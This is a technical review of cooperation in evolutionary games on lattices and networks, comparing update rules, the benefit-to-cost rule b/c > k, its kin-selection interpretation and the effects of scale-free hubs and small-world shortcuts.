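### How robust is the benefit in the prisoner's dilemma?

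Doebeli and Hauert describe the survival of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma as robust. Hauert reached a similar conclusion in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, an earlier survey of lattices and copying rules. Roca and colleagues disagree, because the benefit to cooperation in their simulations practically disappeared under every rule except copying the best.

Roca and colleagues raise two objections to Hauert's earlier survey. First, its simulations ran for only 48 rounds on a 51-by-51 lattice, while populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to settle under rules that involve chance. Hauert kept the runs short so that the edges of the lattice would not affect the result, but Roca and colleagues reply that a larger lattice is the way to test for such effects. Second, the survey compared lattices only with well-mixed populations, so its results could not separate the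 effect of spatial arrangement from that of fixed partners.

The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as robust. Later simulations by Fu and colleagues show that cooperators can survive under proportional imitation if the benefit is at least about seven times the cost. On Roca and colleagues' plane, this limit is near S = −0.18 and T = 1.18, so the favourable games occupy a small corner of the prisoner's dilemma square and contribute little to its average. Doebeli and Hauert acknowledge that the favourable range is small, but emphasize that cooperators would never survive without spatial structure.

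For any particular organism, the ratio of benefit to cost matters more than the average over a square. With eight neighbours and a benefit ten times the cost, cooperators can survive under both copying the best and proportional imitation. With a benefit five times the cost, they can advance along straight fronts under copying the best but die out under proportional imitation. Claiming that a lattice supports cooperation at the lower ratio therefore requires evidence about how strategies spread.

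### The steadier effect in coordination games

A lattice favours cooperation in the stag hunt under all five rules if players have enough neighbours in common and selection is not too weak. In a well-mixed stag hunt, cooperation spreads only if the share of cooperators exceeds a threshold of S/(S + T − 1). On a lattice, each player responds to the share among its own neighbours. Even in a random starting arrangement, some neighbourhoods are above the threshold when the population as a whole is below it.

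Roca and colleagues give an example with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65. Cooperation spreads in a well-mixed population only if cooperators start above 65 per cent, so a population that starts half and half ends in defection. On a lattice with eight neighbours and proportional imitation, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared first, but those in favourable neighbourhoods grew into clusters that took over the population. With copying the best, cooperators took over even when they started as only a third of the population.

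The starting share still matters under proportional imitation, because it affects how many neighbourhoods are above the threshold. It hardly matters in a large population when players copy their most successful neighbour, because one small cluster of a suitable shape is enough.

Local concentration has the opposite effect in the snowdrift game, where cooperators and defectors do equally well when the share of cooperators around them equals the well-mixed equilibrium. If cooperators are clustered, players meet a higher share of them than exists in the whole population, so this balance occurs at a lower overall share. The effect is smaller than in the stag hunt because clusters break up before they grow large.

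This account assumes that the lattice raises the share of cooperating neighbours equally for cooperators and defectors. In the prisoner's dilemma, this would make no difference, because defection is the better reply to any mix of neighbours. Cooperators in that game need a higher share of cooperating neighbours than defectors have. Of the five rules, only copying the best kept clusters compact enough to provide this in many games.

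Despite the larger benefit in the stag hunt, not every lattice leads to the outcome with the higher payoff. On Ellison's ring, where players choose the best reply to their neighbours, hare hunting spreads. In Roca and colleagues' model, players instead copy successful neighbours. A hare hunter can then switch because a neighbour whose own neighbours mostly hunt stag has done well, even if hunting stag is not the hare hunter's best reply to its own neighbours.

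### Births and deaths

The order of births and deaths makes little difference in a large well-mixed population but a great deal on a lattice. Hauert's 2006 study compared proportional imitation, birth-death and death-birth updating on a lattice with eight neighbours. Each interaction involved a player and four of its neighbours. Each cooperator paid a cost to benefit the whole group, and each further contribution was worth nine tenths of the one before. Even the first contributor got back less than it paid, so defection was always the better choice, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

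In Hauert's simulations, with the same payoffs throughout, about a third of the population cooperated under proportional imitation, about 18 per cent under birth-death updating and about 90 per cent under death-birth updating. He ran the simulations for 5,000 generations before measuring cooperation, so Roca and colleagues' objection to the short runs in his earlier survey does not apply to them.

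Birth-death and death-birth updating give different results because they differ in who competes with whom. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator and a defector compete when they are neighbours, so the cooperator has helped its own competitor. Under death-birth updating, they compete for an empty site between them and usually are not neighbours, so the cooperator's help goes to others. For weak selection, this advantage leads to an exact condition on the benefit, the cost and the number of neighbours.

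In the group version of the snowdrift game, the lattice reduced cooperation in a wide range of cases under proportional imitation but in almost none under death-birth updating. In the coordination version, the lattice lowered the starting share that cooperators needed under all three rules.

### Recent comparisons

Two studies from 2026 replace separate test cases with more general schemes. *From Local Payoffs to Global Instabilities* covers two-player games on a lattice with four neighbours, under synchronous copying of the best. It finds where behaviour changes by calculating when a cooperator and a defector at the edge of a small pattern have equal scores. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours scores n + (4 − n)S, and a defector with n such neighbours scores nT. On a straight front, the cooperator scores 3 + S and the defector scores T, so cooperators have the advantage everywhere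 in Roca and colleagues' plane. Smaller patterns need more favourable payoffs to grow. In a 2-by-2 block, each cooperator scores 2 + 2S and each defector beside it scores T, so the block grows only if T is below 2 + 2S.

*A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) extends the comparison to networks whose ties join groups of players instead of pairs. It describes a family of copying rules that differ in how many of their groups players sample and how many members they consult in each. It compares these rules by fixation probability, the chance that a single cooperator or defector eventually takes over the population.

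The table below compares lattices with eight neighbours with well-mixed populations. The last two rows come from Hauert's group games.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the best | Clearly raises cooperation, though still not in most games | Raises it, but depends on timing in some games | Raises it to almost 100 per cent in most games |
| Proportional imitation | Lets cooperators survive only if the benefit is many times the cost | Usually lowers it, but raises it when the cost is low | Raises it strongly |
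| Moran rule | Almost no effect | Small effect in either direction | Raises it slightly |
| Fermi rule, strong selection | Similar to proportional imitation | Usually lowers it | Raises it strongly |
| Fermi rule, weak selection | Almost no effect | Small effect in either direction | Small effect in either direction |
| Birth-death | Lets cooperators survive in a narrow range | Raises or lowers it, depending on payoffs | Lowers the starting share that cooperators need |
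| Death-birth | Lets cooperators survive in a somewhat wider range | Mostly raises it | Lowers the starting share that cooperators need |

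## The benefit-to-cost rule for regular networks

*A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs* (Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, 2006) gives a formula for the donation game under death-birth updating. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperation if the benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, is greater than k. With four neighbours, the benefit must be more than four times the cost. The formula applies when payoffs have only a small effect on who reproduces. It concerns the chance that a single cooperator takes over, not the share of cooperators that a population can maintain.

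### A single cooperator's chances

In a finite population without mutation, chance eventually eliminates one of two competing types. The *fixation probability* of cooperation, ρ_C, is the probability that the descendants of one cooperator, placed at random among N − 1 defectors, eventually occupy every site.

If payoffs had no effect, ρ_C would be 1/N. The whole population would eventually descend from one of its present members, and a cooperator in a random position is as likely as anyone else to be that member. Selection favours cooperation if ρ_C is above 1/N and opposes it if ρ_C is below. In a well-mixed population, according to Hauert's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2007), weak selection gives

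ρ_C ≈ 1/N − w[b + (N − 1)c]/(2N),

where w is the strength of selection. This is below 1/N for every positive b and c.

The criterion is met when a lone cooperator's lineage is more likely to take over the population than it would be by chance alone. In a population of 100, the probability by chance is 0.01, so selection favours cooperation if ρ_C is 0.011, even though the lineage still dies out almost 99% of the time.

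### Why weak selection makes the problem tractable

Under strong selection, the arrangement of cooperators and defectors affects who reproduces, and reproduction changes the arrangement. An exact calculation for a population of N individuals may then have to track all 2^N arrangements.

Under weak selection, fitness is 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff and w is close to zero. Strategies are therefore arranged on the network almost as they would be if payoffs had no effect and each empty place went to the offspring of a random neighbour. The remaining step is to calculate the average payoff advantage across these arrangements. Because terms in w² and higher powers are negligible, the result depends linearly on the payoffs. Ohtsuki and colleagues justify weak selection biologically by noting that any single game is only one of many influences on an individual's fitness.

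### Deriving the rule

Let x be the share of cooperators. Let q(C|C) be the chance that a random neighbour of a cooperator is a cooperator, and q(C|D) the chance that a random neighbour of a defector is one. These are the probabilities p_C and p_D of earlier sections. Since everyone has the same number of neighbours, averaging over the population gives

x = x q(C|C) + (1 − x) q(C|D).

Two numbers, x and q(C|C), therefore determine the frequency of every kind of neighbouring pair. *Pair approximation* ignores larger patterns by assuming that, given an individual's type, the types of its neighbours are independent of one another.

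Suppose first that payoffs have no effect. The number of neighbouring pairs of cooperators changes only when the individual that dies and the parent of its replacement differ in type.

- If a cooperator's offspring replaces a defector, the new cooperator has its parent as one cooperating neighbour. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D), so the number of pairs rises by 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) on average.
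- If a defector's offspring replaces a cooperator, the parent was not part of a cooperating pair. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|C), so the number of pairs falls by (k − 1)q(C|C) on average.

The two events are equally likely. The first has probability (1 − x)q(C|D) and the second x(1 − q(C|C)), and the averaging equation makes these equal. Gains and losses therefore balance when

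q(C|C) − q(C|D) = 1/(k − 1).

Combining this with the averaging equation gives

q(C|C) = (k − 2)x/(k − 1) + 1/(k − 1).

With four neighbours and 10 per cent cooperators, q(C|C) is 0.4 and q(C|D) is about 0.07. Local reproduction alone creates this clustering.

Pair frequencies move towards this balance at a rate that does not depend on w, while selection changes x at a rate proportional to w. When w is small, pair frequencies get close to the balance long before selection has changed x much, and they stay there as x changes.

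**Who wins an empty place.** Now let payoffs have a small effect. An individual dies, and a cooperator and a defector among its neighbours compete for the place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Both received the same payment from the individual that died, so it cancels. The remaining payoffs are

π_C = b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc and π_D = b(k − 1)q(C|D).

The difference between q(C|C) and q(C|D) is 1/(k − 1), so

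π_C − π_D = b − kc.

The cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than the defector. This gives it an extra benefit of b, but cooperating costs it c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the advantage if b/c exceeds k.

**From advantage to fixation.** Adding up the possible replacements gives an average change per death of

w(k − 2)/[(k − 1)N] × x(1 − x)(b − kc).

This has the form of the replicator equation for the donation game, with b − kc in place of −c. Chance also moves x up and down, with a variance per death of (2/N²) × (k − 2)/(k − 1) × x(1 − x). Dividing the average change by the variance gives (wN/2)(b − kc), which is the same at every x. A standard equation for random processes then gives the chance of takeover from a starting share y, which for small w is y + (wN/2)(b − kc)y(1 − y). Setting y = 1/N gives

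ρ_C ≈ 1/N + w(N − 1)(b − kc)/(2N).

With N = 100, k = 4, b = 6, c = 1 and w = 0.001, a single cooperator's chance of taking over a population of defectors is about 0.011, which is above 1/N = 0.01. When b/c > k, a single defector's chance of taking over a population of cooperators is also below 1/N.

### Testing the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k, that everyone has k neighbours, and that the network has no triangles or other short loops, which would make the types of two neighbours depend on each other. The expressions for average change and variance both vanish at k = 2, so the ring needs a separate calculation, which gives the condition b/c > 2.

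Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500 on lattices, random regular networks and other networks, with w = 0.01 and a million runs for each setting. Cooperators needed a benefit-to-cost ratio slightly above k, and the discrepancy was smaller in the larger population.

The method is less reliable for some other games. Ohtsuki and Nowak, in *Evolutionary stability on graphs* (2008), introduced 100 invaders into populations of 10,000 and counted them after five generations. The predictions were very accurate on the honeycomb lattice, where the shortest loops have six ties, fairly accurate on the square lattice, where they have four, and poor on the triangular lattice, where they have three.

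In the donation game, however, triangles do not change the threshold. Exact calculations show that it depends only on N and k if cooperators start in random positions on a regular network. A gift costs c and is worth b whoever receives it, so the calculation requires only the average similarity between pairs of individuals. For public goods games, in which cooperators contribute to a shared pool, Wang and colleagues report that the exact condition includes the clustering coefficient, a measure of how common triangles are, and that pair approximation omits it.

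### Small populations and the return to random mixing

Taylor, Day and Wild, in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (2007), found the exact condition for finite networks in which any two individuals could swap places without changing the network's structure. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, cooperation has the advantage if

b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2).

When k is less than half of N, this becomes

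b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 individuals and four neighbours, the threshold is 98/23, or about 4.3. With eight neighbours it is 98/10.5, or about 9.3.

| Neighbours (k) | Threshold for b/c, N = 100 | Threshold for b/c, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8.01 |
| 20 | 32.7 | 20.1 |
| 40 | 196 | 40.3 |
| 50 | none | 50.5 |

When k is at least half the population size, N/k − 2 is zero or negative, so no benefit is large enough to satisfy the condition. In a complete network, where k = N − 1, subtracting the right side of the condition from the left and dividing by N − 2 gives −c − b/(N − 1). This is the payoff disadvantage of cooperators in a finite well-mixed population, so the well-mixed result is a special case of the network rule.

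The correction can be large in small groups. For a network of ten individuals with three neighbours each, arranged as two linked rings of five, Taylor and colleagues calculate a threshold of 6 instead of 3. With two linked rings of 18, it is 3.4. They tested the formula by simulation on networks of 6 to 20 individuals and found that it accurately predicted when cooperation could spread, even with moderate effects on fitness.

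Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, note that the same threshold holds on every regular network if any fixed number of cooperators start in random positions. Deliberate placement can change the threshold. For instance, putting a second cooperator next to the first lowers it, but the effect of any arrangement disappears as the population grows.

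### When neighbours compete with those they help

Changing the update rule can remove the advantage. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator competes with a defector it has helped. On average, the cooperator has one more cooperator among its k − 1 other neighbours than the defector has among its own, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour, so both receive the same benefits. Only the cooperator bears the cost of helping, c per neighbour, so its payoff is lower by kc, however large b is.

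In pairwise-comparison updating, which uses the Fermi rule, the same two neighbours compete. Ohtsuki and Nowak's *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* (2006) shows that under weak selection this rule leads to the same equation as birth-death updating. Ohtsuki and colleagues also studied an intermediate rule, *imitation updating*, in which an individual either keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. The individual's own payoff therefore also counts, which favours defectors at the edge of a cluster and raises the threshold to k + 2.

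Before biologists studied games on networks, Taylor (1992) considered a similar problem in *Altruism in viscous populations*. The population is divided into patches, each with n breeding females. A helper pays c and provides a total benefit B, shared equally among all the females on its patch, including itself. Each offspring stays on its patch with probability s, and the offspring then present on each patch compete for its n breeding places.

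In the asexual version, the relatedness R between a mother and a random offspring born on her patch satisfies

R = 1/n + (n − 1)s²R/n.

The effect of helping on inclusive fitness is

−c + BR − s²(B − c)R.

The last term counts the relatives that the extra offspring displace. With n = 4 and s = 0.9, R is about 0.64. Even with relatedness this high, the sum is positive only if B is more than 4c, meaning that the helper's own quarter of the benefit must exceed its cost. With s = 0.5, R falls to about 0.31, but the threshold is still 4c. Staying at home increases both relatedness and competition between relatives, and the two effects cancel. In another article, Taylor (1992) notes that Hamilton recognised in 1964 that local competition slows the spread of altruism, and credited the observation to a 1924 paper by J. B. S. Haldane.

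Taylor found that the cancellation depends on when in the life cycle individuals help, and that help just before dispersal can be favoured. On a network, the order of births and deaths matters in a similar way, because it determines who loses a place when someone else has more offspring.

The calculation by Taylor and colleagues makes this exact. Suppose that each birth has a tiny probability μ of producing a mutant. Two individuals are related if they carry unmutated copies of the same ancestral gene. Take one individual as the helper, and let the *gap* between it and any other be the amount by which their relatedness falls short of 1, measured in units of μ. Everyone is the offspring of a random neighbour, give or take a mutation, which leads to two rules:

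- Moving from any other individual to a random neighbour of that individual lowers the average gap by 1.
- Moving from the helper itself to a random neighbour raises the gap from 0 to N − 1. The rise has to offset the N − 1 reductions elsewhere, because averaging over everyone's neighbours counts each individual equally often.

With N = 100 and k = 4, the average gap is 99 after one random step from the helper, 98 after two and 122 after three. It rises at the third step because a quarter of walks are back at the helper after two steps. The third step adds 99 to the gap for those walks and subtracts an average of 1 for the rest, so the overall average becomes 98 − 3/4 + 99/4 = 122.

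Under birth-death updating, a neighbour that receives help has more offspring, and these replace the neighbour's own neighbours, including the helper. Because the helper is one of them, their average gap is 98, compared with 99 for the neighbour. The help therefore replaces slightly closer relatives with slightly more distant ones. The total effect is −b − 99c, the same as in a well-mixed population of 100.

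Under death-birth updating, the neighbour's extra offspring fill empty sites that its rivals' offspring would otherwise have taken. These rivals are three steps from the helper, and their gap is 122, so the help contributes (122 − 99)b = 23b. The cost to the helper benefits its own rivals, which are two steps away, and contributes −98c. Selection therefore favours helping if b/c exceeds 98/23, or about 4.26, the threshold in the table.

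Grafen and Archetti (2008) describe the contrast using "circles of compensation", which measure how far from an individual extra offspring affect competition. They also relax the symmetry condition that Taylor and colleagues placed on the network.

### The replicator equation on graphs

Fixation probabilities are less informative when both types can coexist for a long time, as in the snowdrift game. For such cases, Ohtsuki and Nowak derived an equation for the average share of each strategy on an infinitely large regular network. It is the ordinary replicator equation with altered payoffs.

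For two strategies, A and B, write a_AB for A's payoff against B, and so on. The network adds an amount H to a_AB and subtracts H from a_BA, while payoffs between players of the same type stay the same. For k above 2,

- under death-birth updating, H = [(k + 1)(a_AA − a_BB) + a_AB − a_BA]/[(k + 1)(k − 2)];
- under birth-death or pairwise-comparison updating, H = (a_AA − a_BB + a_AB − a_BA)/(k − 2).

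In both formulas, a strategy gains from earning a high payoff against its own type and from earning more than its opponent when two different strategies meet. Death-birth updating gives more weight to the payoff against its own type.

In the donation game, with A as cooperation, the payoff difference f_C − f_D becomes H − c. Under death-birth updating this equals k(b − kc)/[(k + 1)(k − 2)], which is positive if b/c exceeds k. Under birth-death updating it equals −kc/(k − 2), which is always negative. As k grows, H approaches zero and the equation approaches the one for a well-mixed population. The threshold rises with k but never disappears, because k is always less than half of an infinite population.

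For networks where everyone has four neighbours, the table applies the equation to a donation game with b = 6 and c = 1, the snowdrift game with b = 2 and c = 1, and the earlier stag hunt.

| Game | Well-mixed | Death-birth | Birth-death or pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | All defect | All cooperate | All defect |
| Snowdrift game | 67 per cent cooperate | All cooperate | 83 per cent cooperate |
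| Stag hunt | Stag spreads above 75 per cent | Stag spreads above 70 per cent | Stag declines from any mixture |

In the snowdrift game, death-birth updating always raises the share of cooperators, while birth-death and pairwise-comparison updating raise it only if b/c is above 3/2. Ohtsuki and Nowak point out that the result for birth-death and pairwise-comparison updating agrees qualitatively with Hauert and Doebeli's finding that a lattice can reduce cooperation in this game. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the network affects only the speed of change.

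### Is the rule kin selection?

Hamilton's rule can be written as b/c > 1/r, so the network rule looks like Hamilton's rule with a relatedness of 1/k. Ohtsuki and colleagues note this similarity and call the number of neighbours an inverse measure of social relatedness. Biologists have since disagreed about whether the network rule describes a mechanism separate from kin selection.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) lists "network reciprocity" and kin selection as separate mechanisms. Nowak and colleagues later proposed the name "spatial selection" for the success of cooperators who cluster in physical or other spaces. According to *How does altruism evolve?* (2020), a critical post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, Nowak maintains that population structure could favour altruism even without creating relatedness.

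Kin-selection theorists soon responded with Grafen's *An inclusive fitness analysis of altruism on a cyclical network* (2007), which analysed the ring, and Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter's *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (2007). Taylor and colleagues concluded that the main process is interaction between relatives who live close together because offspring do not move far. Kay, Keller and Lehmann's *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery* (2020) reviewed three decades of claimed alternatives to kin selection and argued that this work had rediscovered the role of relatedness.

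For the donation game under weak selection, the kin-selection theorists have the stronger case. Cooperators have cooperating neighbours because they share recent ancestors with them, and the rule is derived by calculating how often this happens. The inclusive fitness method also gave the exact correction for small populations, which pair approximation did not give.

Relatedness alone does not predict whether cooperation will spread, however. The assortment q(C|C) − q(C|D) is 1/(k − 1) under both death-birth and birth-death updating, yet cooperation can succeed only under death-birth updating. Using this value as r in Hamilton's rule gives a threshold of k − 1, which would be correct if competition were global. Predicting the outcome also requires knowing which relatives are displaced, an effect that inclusive fitness theory includes.

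Network methods also cover more games than the calculation by Taylor and colleagues, which requires effects on fitness to be both small and additive and so excludes the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. When strategies spread by imitation, "relatives" are people who acquired their behaviour from the same source, whether or not they belong to the same family. Treating this as kin selection doesn't change the mathematics, but it uses "kin" more broadly than usual.

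### What changes under stronger selection

Wang and colleagues compare two strengths of selection on a 100-by-100 lattice with wrapped edges and death-birth updating. The game is the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which a defector earns 1.7 from a cooperator. Fitness is exp(βπ), where β is the strength of selection and π is the payoff, and both runs start from a random mixture. At β = 0.01, the pattern looks much like one produced by chance, and one type soon takes over. At β = 0.1, cooperators and defectors coexist in a constantly changing pattern.

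If payoffs add up over neighbours, a defector surrounded by four cooperators earns 6.8. Its fitness is then only 7 per cent higher than that of an individual who earns nothing at β = 0.01, but almost twice as high at β = 0.1. When both types persist, the useful quantity is the number of cooperators, which cannot be found by comparing ρ_C with 1/N.

Whether selection counts as weak also depends on population size. The approximate formula for ρ_C requires wN(b − kc) to be small. It is 0.2 in the earlier example, where w = 0.001 and N = 100, but 20 with the same payoffs and w in a population of 10,000. The approximation then gives a fixation probability of 0.0011, while solving the same equation in full gives about 0.002. Cooperation is still favoured, but the approximation underestimates its advantage by almost half. By contrast, Ohtsuki and Nowak state that the replicator equation on graphs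 is a good approximation in a finite population when w is small but Nw is large.

Stronger selection can reverse a prediction. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation in the donation game, but cooperators survived under proportional imitation in Fu and colleagues' simulations when the benefit was large enough. Proportional imitation also compares two neighbours, but a player never copies a lower-scoring neighbour. Multiplying all payoffs by a small number therefore slows copying without making it more random, so the process never approaches the neutral process on which the weak-selection calculation depends.

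The same reversal occurs in Roca and colleagues' stag hunt with S = −0.65 and T = 0.65. Cooperators need a starting share above 65 per cent to take over a well-mixed population, but under proportional imitation they took over a lattice from a share of one half. For weak pairwise comparison with eight neighbours, the replicator equation on graphs predicts that structure hinders cooperators instead, raising the share they need to 70 per cent. This figure is approximate because the lattice contains triangles.

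## Networks in which some individuals have many more ties

Everyone has the same number of neighbours, or degree, on a regular lattice or a random regular network, but degree usually varies in networks of friends, colleagues or trading partners. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, distinguish three kinds of real network by how much degree varies. In a *single-scale* network, most individuals have close to the average number of ties, and large deviations are very rare. In a *scale-free* network, the share of individuals with k ties falls only as a power of k, so a few individuals, called *hubs*, have many times the average. A *broad-scale* network follows a power law up to a certain degree, and the share drops quickly above it.

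Social networks differ from lattices in other ways too. Some ties are *shortcuts* between people who have no contacts in common. Clustering is uneven. For example, a shopkeeper's relatives may all know one another while the customers are strangers. Ties also differ in strength, because people deal with some contacts daily and with others once a year. *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks* (Iyer and Killingback, 2016) compares the effects of average degree, variation in degree, clustering and the tendency of individuals with similar degrees to be neighbours, using model and real networks.

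Most studies of hubs use the *Barabási–Albert model*, which builds a scale-free network by adding one individual at a time. Each newcomer forms m ties, choosing existing individuals with probability proportional to the number of ties they already have. With m = 2, the average degree is close to four, and in a large network the share of individuals with at least k ties is 6/[k(k + 1)]. Half of all individuals have only two ties, while 1.4 per cent have twenty or more. In a network of 10,000, the largest hub has around 200 ties. If the same number of ties were placed at random, only about one individual in a hundred million would have twenty or more.

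### What changes when sites differ

A new type's chance of taking over does not depend on where it first appears on a lattice, but it can depend heavily on this in a star, where one hub is connected to many leaves. In a star of 100 individuals where payoffs have no effect, death-birth updating favors a new type that starts at the hub. The hub's offspring fill every leaf that becomes empty, while each leaf has only a 1 in 99 chance of filling the hub when it becomes empty. The new type takes over with probability 1/2 if it starts at the hub and 1/198 if it starts at a leaf. Under birth-death updating, a leaf is the better starting position because nearly every birth occurs at a leaf and replaces the hub. The probability is then about 1 in 10,000 from the hub and about 1 in 100 from a leaf.

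The average over all positions is still 1/N, but new types may not appear at random positions. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, consider new types that arise when an individual makes a mistake in copying a neighbour. In a large star where everyone cooperates, the hub has a much higher total payoff than the leaves, so a leaf that compares itself with the hub almost always copies it. Where everyone defects and earns nothing, a leaf copies the hub only half the time. Mistakes therefore produce defectors among cooperators about twice as often as cooperators among defectors, so comparing the two fixation probabilities is not enough to tell which type will be more common in the long run.

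A second difficulty is that no single k describes the population. In the star of 100, the average degree is 1.98, but nobody has two ties. In the Barabási–Albert network above, the average individual has four ties, while the individual at the end of a randomly chosen tie has about eleven. It is therefore unclear which number to use for k in formulas such as b/c > k.

Recent theory often avoids this difficulty by giving every individual the same number of neighbours, k. Pi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations*, let the game between two neighbours change over time, as when a harvest shifts bargaining power from sellers to buyers. They set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0. Under death-birth updating and weak selection, a single cooperator is more likely to take over than a single defector if the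 average of T − 1 − S is below 2/(k − 1), where T is a defector's payoff against a cooperator and S is the cooperator's payoff in the same encounter. The limit is 0.67 with four neighbours and 0.29 with eight. This formula does not apply to a population in which some individuals have four neighbours and others eight, so the limit would have to be calculated for that particular network.

Degree also affects how often individuals play. Suppose everyone starts one encounter per round with a random neighbour. Maciejewski and colleagues show that, if the degrees of neighbours are unrelated, an individual with k ties has 1 + k/k̄ encounters on average, where k̄ is the average degree. With k̄ = 4, an individual with two ties has 1.5 encounters and a hub with 200 ties has 51. Unequal tie strengths could in principle offset this if hubs interacted with each contact less often.

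### Shortcuts between distant players

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz introduced the standard model of shortcuts in 1998. It starts with a ring on which each player has ties to the nearest few players on either side. Each tie then has probability ε of having one end moved to a random player. At ε = 0 the ring is intact, and at ε = 1 the ties are random.

On a ring of 1,000 players with four neighbours each, two random players are about 125 steps apart, and half the pairs among a player's neighbours are neighbours themselves. At ε = 0.1, about 73 per cent of the original triangles survive, because a triangle survives only if all three of its ties stay in place, and 0.9³ is about 0.73. But the shortcuts make players much closer together. A network that combines high clustering with short distances is called a *small-world network*.

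In *Social games in a social network*, Abramson and Kuperman (2001) simulated the weak prisoner's dilemma on such networks, with 1,000 players who copied the best scorer. They also switched one random player's strategy after every round to keep the population from settling into an unchanging state. When players had four neighbours on average and received a payoff of 1.2 for exploiting a cooperator, nearly 40 per cent defected at ε = 0.1, compared with about 20 per cent on more regular and on more random networks.

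Abramson and Kuperman suggest that a few shortcuts spread small groups of cooperators over the network, where they are linked to more defectors, and that many shortcuts connect the cooperators again. They could not explain why, with six neighbours and the same payoff, defection was slightly lower at intermediate values of ε. With eight neighbours there was a small peak in defection, and with ten or more there was no peak. Each figure is an average of only ten runs, so the doubling of defection with four neighbours is better evidence than the small changes with six or eight.

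This kind of rewiring also makes degrees unequal, since some players receive several of the moved ties and others none. Swapping the ends of two ties at a time adds shortcuts without changing anyone's degree. According to *Prisoner's Dilemma on Real Social Networks* (2020), Hauert and Szabó found that small-world networks with equal degrees sustain cooperation even better than square lattices. In contrast, the few shortcuts that Roca and colleagues added to their lattices hardly affected cooperation. The effect of shortcuts therefore depends on the original lattice, the number of neighbours and the copying rule.

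*Social dilemmas, network reciprocity and the small-world property* (2024) compares ε = 0, 0.1 and 1 in the weak prisoner's dilemma. As ε increases, cooperators and defectors coexist over a wider range of payoffs. This doesn't necessarily mean more cooperation, because coexistence can replace full cooperation as well as full defection.

### Cooperation on scale-free networks

Unequal degrees can have a much larger effect on cooperation than shortcuts. In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco put the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game on Barabási–Albert networks and found that cooperation dominated throughout the range of payoffs they studied. Wu, Xu and Wang (2005) obtained the same result for the weak prisoner's dilemma in *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, with 10,000 players, an average of four ties each, and payoffs of up to 2 for exploiting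 a cooperator.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts extended this work to the plane of games that Roca and colleagues later used. Their networks also had 10,000 players with an average of four ties each. Half the players cooperated at the start, and the simulations ran for 10,000 generations before measurements began. Players compared total payoffs under proportional imitation. To allow for different numbers of ties, Santos and colleagues divided the payoff difference by k_max D, where k_max is the larger of the two players' degrees and D is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game.

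Santos and colleagues tested single-scale networks, Barabási–Albert networks, and Barabási–Albert networks in which they had repeatedly swapped the ends of ties. Swapping removes the original model's tendency for the oldest individuals to become the largest hubs and to be tied to one another.

| Network | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-scale | Cooperators survive in some games | Defectors outnumber cooperators only when T is large | Cooperators survive in some games where they would die out in a well-mixed population |
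| Scale-free, ties swapped | Cooperators survive in more games | Cooperators dominate at every T | Cooperators survive in still more games |
| Barabási–Albert | Cooperators survive at lower values of S | Defectors die out everywhere | Defectors die out in games where both types survive after swapping |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of ties between hubs, because the degrees are the same. The single-scale result is harder to interpret. Santos and colleagues compare it with a well-mixed population, so the difference reflects both unequal degrees and fixed partners.

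Wu and colleagues compared the Barabási–Albert network with a random regular network, on which everyone has four ties. Under proportional imitation at high values of b, cooperators dominated the Barabási–Albert network, but hardly any remained on the regular one. Fixed partners alone therefore cannot explain the high level of cooperation on the Barabási–Albert network.

### How hubs stabilize cooperation

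A hub's strategy affects its own future payoff, because its neighbours tend to copy it. In a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, a hub that defects against ten cooperating neighbours with no other ties earns 20, while each neighbour earns −1. Neighbours that copy the hub stop donating to it, and once all ten have switched, it earns nothing.

If the hub and n leaves cooperate, the hub earns 2n − 10, while a defecting leaf earns 2. When more than six leaves cooperate, the hub earns more than the defecting leaves, and they may copy it. Each leaf that copies the hub adds 2 to the hub's payoff, making the hub more likely to be copied again. When fewer than six leaves cooperate, the hub earns less than a defecting leaf and may become a defector.

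Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, find that when individuals play a prisoner's dilemma on networks where some have many more ties than others, cooperation in the whole population changes as it would in a coordination game. In such a game, the more common behaviour spreads. On networks where everyone has the same number of ties, cooperators and defectors tend to coexist, as in a snowdrift game.

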